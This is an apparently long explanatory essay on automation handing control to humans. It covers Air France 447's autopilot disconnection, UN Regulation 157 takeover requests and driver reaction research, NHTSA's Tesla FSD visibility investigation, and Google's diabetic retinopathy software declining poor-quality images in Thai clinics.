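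The flight director bars return automatically when the measured airspeeds agree, but those speeds may still be wrong. Two iced probes, for example, can give similar low readings. The BEA warns that if crews re-engage the autopilot when the bars return, it could fly the aircraft using these readings.

Before the disconnection, the bars guided the pilot to hold the cruising altitude, but from 21 seconds after it they guided him to hold a rate of climb, first 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400. These targets apparently came from the climb he had caused. A line of text on the display named the new mode, but neither pilot read it out, and the pilot who was flying may have thought the bars were still leading him back to his cruising altitude.

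The flight director bars were displayed for most of the time that the continuous stall warning sounded, and could have prompted the flying pilot to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up. The procedure for a stall warning just after take-off uses the same angle. He may have remembered the number and taken the bars as confirmation.

The BEA thinks the flight director bars probably influenced the pilot, but it had to infer this. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) notes that the flight recorder did not store the bars' behaviour, so investigators had to reconstruct it from other data. The bars also cannot explain the first climb, because they were missing for most of its first seconds. Crews are supposed to switch the bars off when airspeed is unreliable, but that helps only if they have already identified the fault. The BEA questioned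 whether the bars should reappear automatically after disappearing.

### What a handover must convey

The autopilot's alarm made it clear that control had passed to the pilots, but they also needed to know why, which readings they could still trust and what to do first.

The monitoring pilot switched the flying pilot's display to different sources of both speed and attitude (the aircraft's pitch and roll). The attitude source did not need changing, because the inertial units that supply attitude data don't depend on the probes. Changing the speed source made things worse, because the original source was about to recover and the new one was still wrong. A message that the attitude was valid and the speeds were not would have given the pilots a reason to keep the attitude source and fly by it.

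The message should not say more about the cause than the computers have established. Ice, water and a disconnected sensor can all produce false speeds, and a wrong diagnosis presented as certain could be worse than none. "Measured speeds disagree" would have been accurate and would have directed the crew to the right procedure without mentioning ice.

The message should probably begin with the first action, because a surprised pilot may read only one line. The BEA similarly says that pilots should practise emergency drills until they can start them before they fully understand the problem. On flight 447, the pilots needed to do very little. In a simulation with no input from the flying pilot, the aircraft rolled gradually but its pitch and altitude changed little. A useful message might therefore have read: "You have control. Keep wings level, hold pitch and thrust. Speeds unreliable. Attitude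 valid. Stall protection lost." The flight director would stay off until a pilot chose to restore it.

Even a good message has to compete with other signals for the pilots' attention. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and the BEA cites research in which people under heavy workload disregarded alarms that conflicted with what they saw. Designers therefore also have to silence or remove signals that no longer help. The flying pilot first pulled back on the stick before he had time to read anything, so no message could have prevented that. A message could have helped in the next 40 seconds, when he could still have lowered the nose easily. A driver taking over from an automated car may have far less time.

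### The case against the pilots

Many people in aviation attribute the crash more to how the pilots flew than to the displays. Lacagnina's *Sustained Stall*, in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, said that crew coordination "vanished" and listed excessive control inputs among the causes. *The Final Chapter*, in Flying, presented the BEA's findings as almost entirely a matter of crew training and expectations.

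The best evidence for this view comes from other crews. The BEA studied 13 earlier events in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Those crews received no better explanation, and nine of the events included a stall warning. Yet all the aircraft stayed within safe limits, and apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Poor displays were therefore not enough to cause a crash. In a separate event in 2003, both pilots of an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM also pulled the nose up hard, but they pushed it down when the stall warning sounded.

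The two copilots on flight 447 also worked together badly. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but gave him no pitch angle to aim for. The flying pilot agreed and lowered the nose a little, but kept climbing and never said what he was trying to do. The monitoring pilot then went back to diagnosing the fault and calling the captain. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, he briefly took control, and the flying pilot took it back without saying anything. The captain had left the less experienced copilot in charge but had not said so in front of both men. The cockpit design made coordination harder, since one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving his sidestick.

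But the earlier events also support the case against the design. The BEA did not find that the crew had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure in any of the 13, and crews in such events often dismissed the stall warning as irrelevant. Airbus, Air France and the authorities had treated the procedure as a safeguard. The absence of serious deviations reassured them, but 13 events without an accident are weak evidence of safety. By the calculation used earlier for Waymo's closed-lane incidents, they are compatible with an accident risk of up to about 21% per event.

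The BEA weighed the two readings by asking whether another crew would have behaved the same way. It concluded that the initial surprise, the neglected procedure and the lack of response to the first stall warning were not peculiar to these pilots. It found the first excessive pull fairly easy to understand as a startled reaction, but could offer only possible explanations for why the flying pilot kept the nose up. Its summary of the accident lists six events, of which the first is the inconsistent speeds and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do. But the BEA does not apportion blame, and it directed its 41 recommendations at regulators and other authorities, covering cockpit design and oversight as well as training.

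### Changes to probes, training and displays

Replacement of the probes began on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. EASA had studied earlier icing events and decided not to make replacement mandatory. In August 2009 it ordered airlines to replace probes of that type on A330s and A340s.

In 2009, pilots learned to respond to a stall by reducing the angle of attack and applying full thrust at the same time, while losing as little altitude as possible. They now learn to lower the nose first and accept that the aircraft will lose height. Simulators in 2009 could reproduce the approach to a stall but not a full one, because manufacturers supplied data only for normal flight. Since 2019, American rules have required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls in a simulator, a reform prompted largely by the Colgan Air crash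 of February 2009.

Displays have been slower to change. The BEA wanted stall warnings to be visual as well as audible, and suggested that showing the angle of attack would help crews understand them. When the speed probes fail on some newer airliners, including the Airbus A350, the computers can replace the lost readings with an estimate based on angle of attack.

### The appeal verdict

French courts considered whether negligence by Airbus and Air France had caused the deaths. A lower court acquitted both companies in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved those mistakes caused the crash. Both companies blamed pilot error. Republic World's *Paris Appeals Court Finds Airbus, Air France Guilty of Corporate Manslaughter* explains that the appeal, heard in Paris over eight weeks between September and December 2025, was a completely new trial. Prosecutors focused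 on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier incidents.

On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports the court's finding that the two were "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The ruling goes further than the BEA's account, which gave the pilots' actions a large role. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reports that Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court. That appeal would deal with points of law rather than what happened in the cockpit.

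## Cars that ask their driver to take over, and displays of how sure the car is

The pilots of flight 447 were at their controls when the autopilot disconnected, but the driver of a conditionally automated (Level 3) car may be watching a film. The driver is allowed to look away but must take back control when the car signals. Engineers call this signal a takeover request and the time it allows the time budget. The design assumes that the car will detect some seconds ahead that it is reaching its limits, and that a person who has not been watching the road can make sense of it within those seconds.

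### The sequence in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets the conditions for approving such systems in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply the UN's vehicle rules. It covers "automated lane keeping systems" (ALKS), which drive on motorways and similar roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned. The regulation first limited them to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. Amendments of January 2023, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

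When the system has to hand over control to the driver, it follows a fixed sequence. The distances below assume that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², which is normally the hardest braking the regulation allows for this kind of stop.

| Time after the request starts | What the car does | Distance covered at 60 km/h | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
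| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and keeps driving | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to stop by itself, with hazard lights on, if the driver has not responded | 167 m | 361 m |
| 14 seconds (60 km/h) or 19 seconds (130 km/h) | Stands still | 201 m | 524 m |

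When the car knows about a limit in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it can easily give the driver half a kilometre, because it has to start the request early enough to stop before the limit. If it discovers the limit on the way, it starts the request on detection, when much less than half a kilometre may be left. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, and allows it to begin its stop after a severe failure without waiting the ten seconds.

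The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements and use of the controls, and it warns a driver who has shown too few of them in the last 30 seconds. If the warning has had no effect after 15 seconds, the car starts a takeover request. According to the copy of the regulation published by MarkLines, a car-industry information service, the car's own screens must stop showing films or games as soon as a request begins, although this does not turn off a phone in the driver's hand.

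Few cars have used these rules or their national equivalents. Honda leased out 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and BMW followed with the 7 Series in 2024. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. Reuters had reported in August 2025 that Stellantis shelved a Level 3 system before it went on sale because of high costs and doubts about demand.

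### How long drivers take

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers published since 2010 and found no single takeover time that applies everywhere. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis led by Bo Zhang, in which the average times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers give a mean of 1.14 seconds. But manufacturers' test drivers are supposed to be watching the road, so this figure probably has little bearing on a driver who is reading a book.

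Drivers take longer to take over in dense traffic. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' tables, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a crowded one. Talking on the phone made little difference. That experiment found no effect of age, but in another, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds and older ones took 4.33. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and when the request combines a visual signal with sound or vibration. They take longer when the car gives them more time, which makes it harder to measure how much time they need.

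Researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. Some measure the time until the driver puts a hand back on the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues reject this measure because the time to the first touch hardly changes from one situation to another, probably since reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. They instead measure the time to the first deliberate input, which studies usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way.

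A deliberate input can still be the wrong one. The flying pilot on flight 447 moved his sidestick almost at once, so his takeover was fast by this definition. Under Regulation 157, when a driver grips the wheel in response to a request, the system may switch off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road. A camera can check where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver has understood what is there.

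The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most to a designer. Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. The older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, about 8% of them would not yet have made a purposeful input to the controls after 7 seconds, and about 1% after 10.

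Seven seconds happens to be the budget that researchers have tested most often. Several of the studies in the review judged it too short, because drivers responded in time but with a poor grasp of what was around them. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues split the budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver takes over, for steering round the obstacle or correcting a first mistake. Across ten studies, subtracting the takeover time from the recommended time budget left an average buffer of 6 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. So the driver's reaction, which most of the research has tried to shorten, accounts for less than a third of the time a takeover seems to need.

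A time budget can also be too long. If the request comes well before anything is visible, a driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that results follow an upside-down U, improving as the budget grows and later declining, though nobody has measured this curve. They attribute much of the decline to inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver, while safety stays high, so a designer worried only about crashes would err toward a longer budget.

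### Requests that adapt to the driver and the road

A car might do better to vary its takeover requests to suit the driver and the road. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator experiments on how to do this. In one, 37 people typed text or searched for items on a tablet while the car drove itself through towns or countryside, and had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. In the other, 29 people saw the request either on a head-up display in their line of sight or on a tablet mounted to the right of the steering wheel.

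Gomaa and colleagues suggest long budgets and the head-up display for events that are not dangerous in complex surroundings, and short budgets and the lower display for dangerous events in simple surroundings. These rules come from comparing fixed settings, so a car that switches between settings still needs to be tested. The experiments measured reaction time by a button press on the steering wheel, a kind of measure Liang and colleagues rejected, but they also collected data on gaze, brain activity and driving.

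The quality of a driver's decision may matter as much as its speed. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, had 315 people rate how much they would gain or lose by following or ignoring a car's suggestion in several situations. They then valued each choice as

pG + (1 − p)G′

where p is the probability that the car's suggestion is right, G is the rated gain from the choice if it is right, and G′ is the gain if it is wrong. Suppose the car suggests braking, and a driver rates braking at 8 if there is a hazard and −2 if there isn't, and carrying on at −10 and 1. If the car is right 90% of the time, braking is worth 7.0 and carrying on −8.9. If it is right only 10% of the time, braking is worth −1.0 and carrying on −0.1, so the driver should ignore it.

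In simulator studies with 54 drivers each, drivers made choices close to the best available by this measure when they had more than 3.5 seconds. With less time, they used a simple cautious response, such as always avoiding the collision, whatever the car suggested. That is often sensible, but it means drivers don't use advice included in a very late request. Zhang and colleagues also tried alarms that grew more urgent as a driver's choices moved away from the best ones. The results were encouraging, but only eight people took part in that trial and four in its follow-up. Drivers' own ratings also determine which choice counts as "best", and drivers may be wrong about the road.

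A car that adapts the timing of its takeover requests to the driver can give at most d/v seconds of warning, where d is the distance at which it detects its limit and v is its speed. It can delay the request for an alert driver, but it can give a drowsy driver more time than that only by slowing down. If the car detects its limit 250 metres away, the maximum warning is 6.9 seconds at 130 km/h and 11.3 seconds at 80 km/h. Slowing as soon as something looks doubtful therefore helps every kind of driver, and the car doesn't have to estimate how alert the driver is.

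### Confidence on the dashboard

A display of how well the car can drive itself could prepare drivers before the car asks them to take over. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues put 59 drivers in a simulated snowstorm and showed some of them a graphic of the car's ability to drive itself. Those drivers took control sooner when they needed to, even though they could attend more to other tasks, and they trusted the car less. In the same year, Johanna Beller, Matthias Heesen and Mark Vollrath had drivers do other tasks in a simulator while the automation drove. Some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. These drivers kept a greater margin before a collision when the automation failed, and they gave the system higher trust ratings.

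The two results on trust can both be true. A driver should trust a car less in snow that it can't handle, and may reasonably trust a car more for showing when it is unsure. In 2019 Alexander Kunze and colleagues found a drawback to such displays. In their simulator, drivers who had a display combining a stylised heartbeat with a number took over more safely, but the display increased their workload and made them worse at the visual task they were meant to be free to do. A Level 3 car is meant to let the driver stop watching, and a display that needs regular glances takes away some of that freedom.

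In a simulator, the experimenters control both the road and the gauge, so they can make it show rising uncertainty before the trouble starts. A real car has to calculate its uncertainty from whatever its computers hold at that moment, including sensor readings, labels and scores. Suppose low sun hides a stopped lorry from the cameras and the computers end up in the same state as on an empty road. The display will then show the same confidence in both cases, whatever formula it uses and whether it conveys the result by colour, sound or words.

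A confidence display therefore can't warn the driver of a silent failure. It can help in conditions the car recognises as difficult, such as snow it has detected, but it doesn't help the car recognise them. Engineers can turn some silent failures into ones the car can report by training it to recognise a dazzled camera, or by adding radar, which might detect the lorry and so put the computers in a different state.

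A picture of what the car has detected also depends on s and would look the same with or without the lorry. But the driver can compare the picture with the view through the windscreen, which isn't possible with a figure of 92%. If the car draws a box round every vehicle it has found and there is no box round the lorry, the driver has a reason to brake.

### An experiment with silent failures

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, used 48 drivers in a moving simulator to test displays of what the car had detected and where it planned to go. The simulated car was at Level 2, so drivers were supposed to watch the road. One group had no display. A second saw coloured boxes round the objects the car had detected, a third saw a green line showing its planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, and a fourth saw both. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

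Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as roadworks or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The car gave no warning. In the groups with displays, the hazard had no box, the green line ran straight through it, or both. Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 events analysed, on average about 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened.

The type of display had no statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Darkness and hidden hazards made success much less likely. But Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant indirect effect for all three displays. Drivers with a display rated their own awareness of the situation higher, and drivers who rated their awareness higher were more likely to succeed.

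This result calls for caution. Drivers filled in the awareness questionnaire after each event, when they knew whether they had reacted, so success could have raised the rating as easily as awareness produced the success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. For the planned path, the estimated indirect benefit of 0.33 is offset by an estimated direct effect of −0.34. The direct estimate is too uncertain to be evidence of harm, but together the two suggest no overall gain from the green line. For the boxes, the two estimates add up to a benefit of about 0.44. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of display type, so it could have missed a real benefit.

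Drivers who saw boxes alone rated their awareness higher than those who saw boxes and the path together, perhaps because the combined display was cluttered. Both displays that included the path raised drivers' trust in the car, by about 16 and 21 points on a scale where the average was 46. The path was drawn as a smooth green line, which may make the car look competent even when the line leads into a pedestrian. Every driver had just watched the car fail to detect things, so higher trust is a strange result to want, although Wang and colleagues present it as a strength of showing the car's planned path.

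The study about night driving supports few conclusions because its tables show lower awareness at night, while its discussion proposes a theory of "night-time vigilance" based on awareness being higher.

The experiment also makes any display of this kind look more effective than it would be in everyday driving, because participants practised with a silent failure beforehand and then experienced six more in one session, so they knew to look for missing boxes. On a real commute the boxes will be right for weeks before one is missing, and Bainbridge thought people could keep up their attention on that sort of task for only about half an hour.

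### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in poor visibility. The agency asked whether the system could detect such conditions and respond to them properly, whether there had been similar crashes, and what Tesla had changed.

When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this software either did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them the car had lost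 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The agency counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. It thinks there may have been more, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling kept it from searching consistently. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the detection software the next day, 28 June 2024. Tesla analysed the crashes and concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

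However well designed a warning is, a display can't tell the driver that the cameras are dazzled unless the software detects it. Six crashes that even the improved software would not have affected illustrate this limit. Tesla has also claimed that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" removes the problem of glare at its source. NHTSA reported in March that it did not know when Tesla had introduced the technique or which cars had it.

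On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that this step typically precedes a recall and that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The question has narrowed since 2024. NHTSA (2026) will now assess whether the system can detect that its vision has degraded and "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond".

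NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, shows what the agency means by sufficient time. The letter asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction that has come into view, how long it then takes to issue any alert, and how long the driver has between the alert and the system's switching off. The first two intervals show how much of the available time passes before the driver is warned. Tesla must also list the conditions that the system cannot recognise. The letter sorts alerts into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing", which suggests that the car may record some degradation that drivers never learn about.

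NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it couldn't handle, or that they needed to act. In the letter, the agency also demands everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. A Chinese news item, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relays an Electrek report that Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. It adds that the investigation covers a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that is right, the change made the warning easier to miss for drivers who were looking elsewhere.

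A serious objection to calling any of this a defect is that the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to watch the road throughout, and can see fog as well as any camera. In Europe, UN Regulation 171, in the text published by EUR-Lex, leaves responsibility with the driver when such assistance is on. On this view, the driver's attention is the actual safeguard, and a missing alert removes only a courtesy.

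The objection is weaker because drivers can't tell what the cameras can see. Glare that a driver can handle by lowering the sun visor may blind a camera, so the road can look manageable to the driver just as the car stops detecting vehicles. The driver has also had weeks of evidence that the system works. Making drivers responsible for noticing a failure doesn't give them a way to notice it. According to the letter of 2 July, the agency must also judge the information that a car provides.

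### Should cars hand over to their drivers at all?

Google stopped developing cars that hand control back to the driver years before most carmakers had tried the idea. In 2013 it let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on motorways, and filmed them. Some put on make-up, played with their phones or fell asleep. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the company had dropped the feature because people who had lost track of their surroundings found it hard to take over. The company then built cars that need no driver.

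When a car asks its driver to take over, the driver can put a hand on the wheel in two or three seconds but may need ten or more to drive well, and the slowest drivers need longer. Better requests can help, and so could a message that tells the driver what has failed and what to do first, but neither gives the driver more time than the car's sensors allow.

The argument against handovers doesn't apply to all of them, because they differ greatly in how much notice they allow. A car approaching its motorway exit can ask its driver two minutes ahead to get ready, ask again, and pull into a service area if the driver doesn't respond. The driver doesn't have to step in to prevent a crash, and still gets most of the benefit of automation on a long journey. Removing this kind of handover would mean waiting for cars that can drive everywhere.

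The unplanned request with a ten-second limit is much harder to defend. Regulation 157 already requires the car to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond, so in principle it doesn't need the driver. But a car stopped in its lane on a motorway is itself a hazard. If 100,000 cars each made one unplanned request a week, and 1% of drivers hadn't responded after ten seconds, there would be 1,000 stops a week, some of them in fast traffic. These stops would be much less dangerous if the car could move to the hard shoulder first. The 2023 amendments introduced rules for changing lanes, which allow systems to move out of their lane before stopping.

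A car that can always reach a safe place without help, on the roads and in the weather it was designed for, is a Level 4 car. Eliminating the emergency handover therefore requires a better fallback, with more sensors, backup brakes and steering, and probably a narrower operating domain. Regulators could require this and still let drivers take over whenever they wished. It would add considerable expense to a product that has already sold poorly, and the system would still depend on people. Waymo's cars have no driver, so they called on remote staff when they were unsure about San Francisco's dark traffic lights, but there were too few staff.

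Human backup often works, which is a fair argument for handover. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, drivers rescued the car from about 85% of the failures it had not detected. That is valuable if the car would otherwise have crashed every time, but it is a poor basis for telling drivers that they may watch a film, because those who caught the failures had been looking at the road.

Most carmakers that avoid Level 3 sell Level 2 systems rather than moving to Level 4. These systems drive on more and more kinds of road, but the driver remains responsible. This saves carmakers the cost of building a car that can stop safely by itself, but drivers no longer have a guaranteed ten seconds to take over. If a Level 2 system fails silently, the driver has to take over without any request.

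## Eye screening in Thai clinics: a system that declines to answer

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer those who may need treatment. From late 2018, Google tested software in Thai clinics that graded these photographs within minutes. When a photograph was too poor, the software declined to grade it, which researchers call abstention. Abstaining spares the patient a wrong result, so it seems an easier fallback than having to find somewhere safe to stop a car, sometimes at speed. But in the Thai clinics, each refusal made extra work for a nurse and often meant a journey for the patient.

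### The nurses' routine

Thailand set up a national screening programme in 2013, initially aiming to screen 60% of people with diabetes in each region, but it had few specialists. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists, for about 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Half of these doctors practised in Bangkok, while most patients lived 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work.

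*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses photographed each patient's retinas and looked at the pictures first. Most nurses felt able to tell whether disease was present but didn't know how to grade its severity, so an ophthalmologist elsewhere decided who needed an examination. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and usually had results one to two weeks later. They sent some of the worrying ones by instant message and typically heard back within days.

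Over eight months, the researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. A separate study measured the software's accuracy at the same time. Nurses hoped the software would improve their grading and back up their assessments, which some felt doctors dismissed.

### More than a fifth refused

The software had been more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. But its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set quality. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that in the clinics the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

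Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. In *From Proof of Concept to Production*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng discusses the study and mentions clinics that took pictures with the ceiling lights on. He also describes a nurse who could not get one clean image of a retina, took two partial ones, and wanted a diagnosis from the pair. An ophthalmologist could have compared the two, but the software could not combine them.

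Slow internet connections added to the delays because the software ran on remote computers. Uploading one image took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 am and the clinic had screened only ten of them in its first two hours.

At first, a patient whose image the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The patient could lose a day's pay, and the trip was long for anyone without a car. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected an image in which they saw no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking or editing it. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses also discouraged patients from joining the study because of the time, cost and travel a referral could involve.

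Before the software was introduced, nurses emailed slightly dark photographs like any others, and an ophthalmologist who knew the clinic's camera might well have been able to read them. The software rejected photographs below its quality threshold, so those patients had to see an ophthalmologist in person.

At national scale, screening 60% of 4.5 million people would mean 2.7 million patients. If the software refused one in five of them, 540,000 would need an appointment, or 360 for every ophthalmologist in the country. The real number could differ because the reported refusal rate is for images, not patients.

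A refusal can also hide harm from the people measuring the software. Suppose the software refuses 200 patients, ten of whom have disease that threatens their sight, and four of those ten never make the journey to a specialist. Their disease goes undetected, but a count of the software's wrong answers doesn't include them because it gave them no answer. To find this harm, somebody has to follow the refused patients and record whether they reached a specialist.

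Refusals were not necessarily mistakes, because human graders also reject many photographs. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, which used a hand-held camera, 31.0% of 700 people had at least one eye that a physician could not grade. With drops to widen the pupils, the figure fell to 11.4%. Drops take time to work and blur the patient's vision for a few hours, but that is usually better than a second journey. A clinic still shouldn't ignore an unreadable photograph. In the same study, even the reference examination was impossible in 40 eyes, 37 of them because of advanced clouding of the lens, which itself needs an eye doctor.

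According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Google's team stopped automatically referring patients whose images the software could not grade. Instead, eye specialists began reviewing those images alongside the patients' medical records. The software still gave no result for these images, but a specialist could now settle many cases without the patient leaving home. The reviews took up specialists' time, however, and Thailand was using the software because it had too few specialists.

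### What became of the programme

*A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* treats the deployment as a "No-Go" case that reduced the quality of care. This seems harsh for a supervised study of consenting patients that was designed to find such problems before a wider launch. But the complaint about timing has some merit, because European approval, which also covered Thailand, focused on accuracy and did not require evidence that patients would benefit.

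The software remained accurate outside the laboratory. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software detected 91.4% of people with sight-threatening disease (its sensitivity), compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work. It correctly cleared 95.4% of people without such disease (its specificity), almost the same share as the specialists.

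Those patients were screened between December 2018 and March 2020, before Beede and colleagues published their findings. The system was therefore probably highly accurate while still often refusing to grade images, and the 2022 figures do not show that the problem had since been fixed. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, but that includes people with disease or poor eyesight as well as those with ungradable images. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, described the benefits for care delivery as an open question, including whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to follow up a referral.

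The programme still grew. In 2024 Google began licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand, including the Bangkok company Perceptra as its Thai partner. Hagen's *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand* gives a goal of six million screenings. Hassidim and Chou's *Google Research at The Check Up* (2026) puts the total at more than one million across India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. Patients could get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. Hassidim and Chou work for Google, and their summary gives no refusal rate.

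Independent evidence about the wider field supports the accuracy of these systems but covers almost nothing else. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) reviewed six studies of various systems in poorer countries and found consistently high accuracy, but could not combine the results because data were missing. A system that worked at launch also needs checking later. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), which evaluated Google's model after about 600,000 patients, notes that performance could drift because of changes in how staff take the pictures, in camera calibration and in the patients themselves.

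### When should a system decline?

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for abstention decades ago, for machines that read printed characters. Let q be the probability that the system's answer is wrong, E the cost of an error, and R the cost of a referral. Answering costs qE on average and referring costs R, so the system should refer when

q > R / E

If an error counts as 10 units of harm and a referral as 1, the system should refer every case where its chance of error is above 10%. This rule assumes that the specialist is always right. If specialists are wrong in 5% of these cases, the expected harm of a referral is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 units, and the threshold rises to 15%.

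A system's coverage is the share of cases it answers. Refusing more cases lowers coverage and usually raises accuracy on the rest. Suppose a batch of 1,000 photographs contains 600 easy ones, on which the software is wrong 1% of the time, 200 fairly easy ones (5%), 120 difficult ones (15%) and 80 very difficult ones (40%).

| Photographs the software answers | Coverage | Accuracy on those | Errors | Total cost if a referral costs 0.3 | Total cost if a referral costs 1 | Total cost if a referral costs 3 |
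|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 93.4% | 66 | 660 | 660 | 660 |
| All but the very difficult | 92% | 96.3% | 34 | 364 | 420 | 580 |
| Easy and fairly easy | 80% | 98.0% | 16 | 220 | 360 | 760 |
| Easy only | 60% | 99.0% | 6 | 180 | 460 | 1,260 |

With a referral cost of 1, the software should answer the easy and fairly easy photographs, as the 10% threshold implies. If a referral means a day's travel and the referral cost is 3, it should refuse only the very difficult ones. If a specialist can glance at the photograph from an office and the referral cost is 0.3, it should refuse all but the easy ones. The right threshold depends on what happens to a refused case, so a developer can't set it from the images alone. A developer who reports only accuracy on answered cases will also be tempted to make the software refuse too many, because the 99% in the last row looks best even when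 that row has the highest total cost in the table.

The threshold in the Thai clinics was instead based on image quality, which is only a rough guide to the chance of error. A photograph with a dark corner may still show the disease clearly in the middle, and a sharp one may show an ambiguous spot. The quality check is useful because it doesn't rely on the grading model's confidence, which may be badly wrong on images unlike those in training. But somebody still has to check how often the software would have been wrong on the images it refuses.

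### When the stated confidence is wrong

The cost rule needs the true chance of error, but a system has only an estimate. Suppose the software reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 photographs but is right on only 80% of them. Because it estimates a 5% chance of error, it answers them all. Its 200 errors cost 2,000 in total, whereas referring all the photographs would have cost 1,000.

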